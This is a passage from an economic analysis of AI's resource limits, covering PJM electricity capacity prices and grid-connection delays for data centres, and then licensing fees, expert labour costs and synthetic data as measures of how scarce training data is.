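PJM (2026) also plans to buy the missing capacity separately, through contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. It plans to take offers in March 2027 and charge the cost to the areas where large users are growing. The $555 limit is almost exactly the price that the cap kept the main auction from reaching, so an analyst who follows only that auction will miss this price.

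Quantities can also overstate scarcity, because the shortfall depends on a forecast. PJM has no queue for new users and relies on utilities to report the data centres they expect, some of which will never open. In *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026), Jefferies analysts say the separate purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, a fall of more than 90%, because utilities have lowered their forecasts.

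For the same reason, PJM's market monitor and consumer advocates want to postpone the December auction until PJM takes data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM wants to go ahead on 9 December. The cap will still apply to that auction. The following auction, due in May 2027, is the first outside the current agreement, so it may be the next chance to see the price move.

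### Eight cents an hour

Even an uncapped electricity price would be a weak indicator of how close AI is to a limit, because AI companies hardly need to react to it. Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling and other overhead, draws 1.4 kilowatts. At $60 per MWh, its electricity costs 8.4 cents an hour. Doubling the price would add another 8.4 cents, less than 4% of the $2.35 an hour that an H100 rented for in March 2026. Even at the $110 per MWh estimated for Three Mile Island, the electricity would cost only 15 cents an hour.

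If the owner passed on the whole increase, and customers used about 5% less computing for every 10% rise in rent, doubling the price of electricity would reduce their computing use by about 2%. That response is less than half as strong as the one Hamilton estimated for oil buyers in 2008. With rents well above running costs, owners might not reduce their power use at all. Under the earlier assumptions for the H100, an owner would keep the chip running until electricity cost about $1,400 per MWh, more than 20 times as much.

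Capacity charges make just as little difference. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive estimates that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. A data centre of that size could run about 7,100 of these chips. With 80% of them rented at $2.35 an hour, it would take in $9.8 million a month, and the new charge would be 0.7% of that revenue.

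Other customers feel the increase much more. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. But households and factories pay the auction price too, so much of the bill falls on them. A high price could eventually lead them to use less, which would leave more power for AI. So far there is little sign of this in the auctions. In the latest one, offers from customers willing to cut their use at peak times fell by 277 MW.

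Electricity is therefore more likely to limit AI by being unavailable than by being expensive, and a price stuck at its cap does not show when supply is about to run short.

### Waiting times and sites with power

The time it takes to get power measures the limit more directly. In November 2026, PJM proposed to review new data centres and new power plants together in a one-year study, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The year covers only the review, and building any new lines or substations would take additional time.

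Power plants often face longer delays than the grid-connection review. PJM's current review takes one to two years, but by December 2025 about 57 GW of projects had passed it and could start construction. The next auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new capacity. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because PJM credits solar and wind farms with much less than their full output, and some projects may have cleared in earlier auctions. Still, the gap is so large that something other than the review is probably holding projects back. PJM blames local opposition, permits, supply chains and financing.

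Delivery times for gas turbines measure one of those obstacles. In May 2025, S&P Global reported that American buyers were waiting as long as seven years. With a wait that long, a newly ordered plant could not enter service by 2028 at any electricity price. Like a connection queue, an order book can contain speculative requests, so an analyst should also check how many buyers have paid deposits.

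Transmission limits show where power is hardest to get. For 2029/30, PJM cut its estimate of how much power northern Illinois could import in an emergency by 68%, partly because of data centres. Neither northern Illinois nor Dominion's area in Virginia could import as much as it might need. A data centre developer in either area could face a long wait even if power were plentiful elsewhere.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by paying more for a site that already has power. One megawatt runs about 714 of the chips in the example. In March 2026, each chip earned 54 cents per rented hour above the full cost of owning and running it. At 80% use, getting the megawatt a year earlier would be worth about $2.7 million, or five times what a year's electricity would cost at $60 per MWh. If the company had already bought the chips but had no power for them, each would lose $1.90 per rentable hour,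 and the megawatt would be worth about $9.5 million. A premium that large would be much stronger evidence of a power shortage than a 5% rise in solar contract prices, but it would be part of a private land or lease deal and might never appear in an electricity price index.

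## Fees for training data

Most fees for training data are part of private deals, as is the premium for a site that already has power. AI developers train language models on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, and for years they paid almost nothing for the text. Since 2023 they have also bought licences from publishers and websites, and a few of the prices are public.

### The known prices

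*AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from former licensing executive Rob Kelly's newsletter Media and the Machine, counts 91 public deals up to June 2026. Kelly repeats a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. If so, public deals are 1% to 2% of the total. Many of the public deals do not disclose a price.

Most figures in the table come from the business site Quartz. The Meta fee comes from *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), and the book price from *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data* (Barcott, 2025).

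| Seller and buyer | Reported terms | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | $50 million or more |
| News Corp, Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Up to $50 million |
| Reddit, all data contracts in its 2024 prospectus | $203 million over two to three years | $68–102 million |
| New York Times, Amazon | $20–25 million a year | $20–25 million |
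| Axel Springer, OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years | $13 million |
| Financial Times, OpenAI | $5–10 million a year | $5–10 million |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | $5,000 a title for three years | $1,667 a title |

The book price became public only because HarperCollins needed its authors' permission and some of them disclosed the offer. Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company amid rising copyright tensions* (2024) quotes $2,500 a book from the offer letter, which is probably the author's half of the $5,000 to be split with the publisher.

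The newest deals are even less informative. Meta's agreement with the magazine publisher Condé Nast became known in November 2026 after its departing chief executive mentioned it at a staff meeting, but the fee is unknown. In the same month, Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, described a licence from the Associated Press, also at an undisclosed price. Scott Purcell, co-founder of an independent publisher, told AdNews that News Corp's OpenAI deal is an exception (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026), so the best-known price may be one of the least typical.

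These fees could be compared by price per token, but most of them are for access to everything a publisher has, with no stated quantity. Only Microsoft's price for books converts easily. *Will we run out of data*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token, so an 80,000-word book has about 100,000 tokens and Microsoft's price comes to five cents per token. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human text. At five cents each they would cost $15 trillion, so Microsoft's price for selected nonfiction cannot be close to the going rate for text in general.

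### Selling the same text twice

Economists call training data non-rival because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Smelting uses up ore, but a book is still available after a model has trained on it. Reddit has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI, and News Corp has sold to both OpenAI and Meta. Unless the first buyer paid for exclusive rights, an owner who sells a licence today can sell another tomorrow, so the fee contains no scarcity rent.

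Delivering another copy costs almost nothing, so the fee can fall anywhere between zero and what the text is worth to the buyer. Suppose an archive is worth $30 million to each of three developers. A publisher with good lawyers might get $20 million from each, and a weaker one $1 million, for equally scarce text. People who sell their own data have the least bargaining power. Quartz reports that members of Vana, a company that pools personal data, typically receive a few dollars.

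Text can still run out for a particular developer. A model learns less from each further pass through the same pages, which is why Silicon Canals, a technology news site, calls the approaching limit one of "diminishing novelty". A developer near that limit should be willing to pay more for text it has never used, such as private archives. But developers have already copied much of what news publishers put on the open web, so when they pay for those articles, they are often paying for permission to use them.

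### What permission is worth

In the United States, whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted work depends largely on fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's consent. If training on a lawfully bought copy is fair use, the developer owes nothing beyond the purchase price, however scarce good text becomes.

Suppose a developer has trained on a publisher's archive and sees a 20% chance that a court will order it to pay $100 million. Leaving aside legal costs, the developer should be willing to pay up to $20 million to settle. If a ruling in another case raises the chance to 40%, the limit doubles to $40 million, although the archive is the same. Some deals openly combine a legal settlement with a commercial agreement. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI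 this way.

The fees also bear on whether training is fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the work. In an early lawsuit, an economist working for Anthropic argued that a competitive market in licences for training data would be "impracticable". Barcott, whose books are in a pirated data set, thinks the licensing deals made since then have undermined that defence. If so, a developer that pays one publisher strengthens the claims of the others, which raises the next fee for a reason unrelated to the supply of text.

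Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers in September 2025 shows why a legal payment is a poor measure of scarcity. The company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. The amount per work is comparable to HarperCollins's $5,000, but it paid for something different. Nicholas Bräuer, general counsel of the e-book distributor Bookwire, told an industry event covered by Publishers Weekly that Anthropic was paying for its illegal use of the data sets and not for the training, which was fair use. On that reading, buying one copy of each book for, say, $20 would have cost Anthropic $10 million, and the settlement cost 150 times as much because of how the company got its copies.

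### From archives to live answers

Kelly's later count had reached 99 deals by September 2026, when The Media Copilot interviewed him for *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. Kelly estimates that training is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of them. Developers are increasingly paying for live access, which lets an AI system look up information while answering a question. Kelly counted two deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026.

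Anthropic seems to have started paying for news when it needed information that was only minutes old. In August, media executives said that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair use and did not plan to buy licences. Its later deal with the Associated Press supplied polling data for election night, which no archive could have contained.

Payment for live access depends mostly on how many questions people ask and how useful the answers are. If twice as many users ask about local news, fees based on use could double even if training text were unlimited. Some of the payment makes up for lost visitors, since people who get an answer from a chatbot may never open the source. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit wants its next deals to provide money and also bring users back to its site.

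Fees for live access could eventually produce a unit price, but so far the formulas are private. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, describe a Google pilot that pays when content "significantly" contributes to an answer. Publishers see a monthly total but not how Google calculates it. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence in November and that its payments depend on how an answer uses the content and whether the answer credits the publisher.

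The move away from archives may mean that developers no longer need much more text for training, or that they have already used most of what publishers can offer. Kelly argues that models have not run out of material, because people record more of the world every year. The deal counts are consistent with either explanation.

### The cost of making new data

In AI, the closest equivalent to the cost of finding new ore is the cost of producing new data. Developers pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write example answers and grade a model's attempts. They also buy practice environments, such as a copy of a shopping website where an AI agent has to complete an order and a program checks the result. Unlike an old article, this data has to be newly made, so its price has to cover the cost of making it.

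Spending on training data has grown quickly. Mercor, which hires experts for AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from model developers. By June, its annualized revenue was $2 billion. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year.

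Mercor's growth may overstate growth in the whole market. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the 2024 revenue of an older supplier, Scale AI, at more than $1.4 billion. Meta has since mostly absorbed Scale, so some of Mercor's new business may have come from Scale's former customers.

Higher spending also doesn't mean that each hour of work costs more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys. But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covered 3,988 open roles on 4 December 2026, found that median rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. A range that wide probably includes very different kinds of work.

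A change in the mix of work can increase average pay even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose four fifths of the hours go to generalists at $20 and one fifth to lawyers at $200, for an average of $56. If developers then split the hours equally between the two groups, the average nearly doubles to $110. To detect a shortage of experts, an analyst would need to compare pay for the same expertise and task over several years, and the public job listings don't provide that data yet.

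Mercor's accounts are weak evidence that experts are not the bottleneck. Mercor pays experts about two thirds of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor expects 46% in 2027. If good experts were getting much harder to find, they should be able to demand a larger share of what customers pay. The margin could also have risen because Mercor sold more products that need fewer expert hours.

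The price of a practice task also depends on the price of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much computing a developer will soon spend on each task. A model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

If developers use the task in five runs, they spend $2,400 on computing for it. A better task that made this computing 10% more useful would be worth up to $240 more. However, Mechanize has an interest in tasks being expensive, and $15 is a high price for a developer's own tokens. At $3, the better task would be worth only $48 more. At either price, developers will pay more for a good task when models make longer attempts, even if the number of people who can write one stays the same.

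### Synthetic data as a backstop

Model-generated text could cap the price of human text, as a backstop technology caps the price of ore. In 2024 Epoch AI thought this synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Since then, researchers have produced hundreds of billions of useful training tokens by having small models rewrite web pages, in one case for as little as a thirtieth of what earlier methods cost.

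If a small model could rewrite text for ten cents per million tokens, a hypothetical but modest price, a trillion tokens would cost $100,000. The amount of text in a HarperCollins book would cost one cent. If the rewritten text were a perfect substitute for the book, developers would pay $5,000 for the book only to avoid a lawsuit.

Synthetic data is a much better substitute for some kinds of data than for others. Rewriting a page can make its contents easier to learn, but it adds no facts and still needs the original page. A model also can't generate election results before the votes are counted. For a mathematics problem, a model can generate millions of attempts and a program can check the answers, but a difficult legal opinion may still need a lawyer to grade it. As a backstop, synthetic data should therefore hold down the price of ordinary text and checkable problems, with less effect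 on the price of recent news and expert judgement.

### Prices as the text runs out

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens has a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that developers will fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032. The estimate dates from June 2024, but Silicon Canals was still relying on it in September 2026.

Epoch AI has revised this date before because usable text, like oil reserves, grew as people found better ways to use it. In 2022, it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It then learned that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised its estimate of the stock of high-quality text about fivefold. It also learned that models can benefit from several passes through the same text, which raised the effective stock another two to five times.

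The date when developers use up the stock of text also depends on what they choose to build. They may train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI projected that they would use up the stock by 2027 if they trained on five times as much text as would minimize training costs, and by 2025 if they trained on 100 times as much.

Licence fees have not clearly risen as this period approached. Quartz wrote that prices were rising, but it mostly compared different sellers. News Corp's deals come closest to showing how the price from one seller has changed. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay it about $50 million a year, and Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $50 million a year. After inflation, the later price is slightly lower, though the two buyers may have received different rights.

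Reddit's results are also mixed. Its chief executive said in 2025 that its data had become "more essential" since the first deals. But Reddit announced no new data deal in July 2026, and its shares fell 21% the next day. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, still grew by 35% in the year to the third quarter, to $48 million. That growth could reflect higher fees or more customers.

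Fees for training data can stay flat even if text is running out. Unlike a trader who stockpiles metal, a developer that expects to run out of text can copy the public web now without leaving less for its rivals, so there is little reason for the price to rise before the shortage arrives.

Epoch AI proposed a different test, which compares total spending on data and computing. In 2024, developers spent far more on computing, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that growth rate, Anthropic spent about $26 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. If it spent $1 billion on practice environments over the same period, that was about 4% of what it spent on computing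 and infrastructure.

By Epoch AI's test, data is therefore far from the main limit. The comparison understates data's importance, because much of the computing serves customers and Anthropic also buys other kinds of data. But even if only a quarter of the spending on computing went into developing models, it would still be more than six times what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments. The test would miss a shortage that money can't fix, such as too few people having a skill that models need to learn, because a developer won't spend much on data it can't find.
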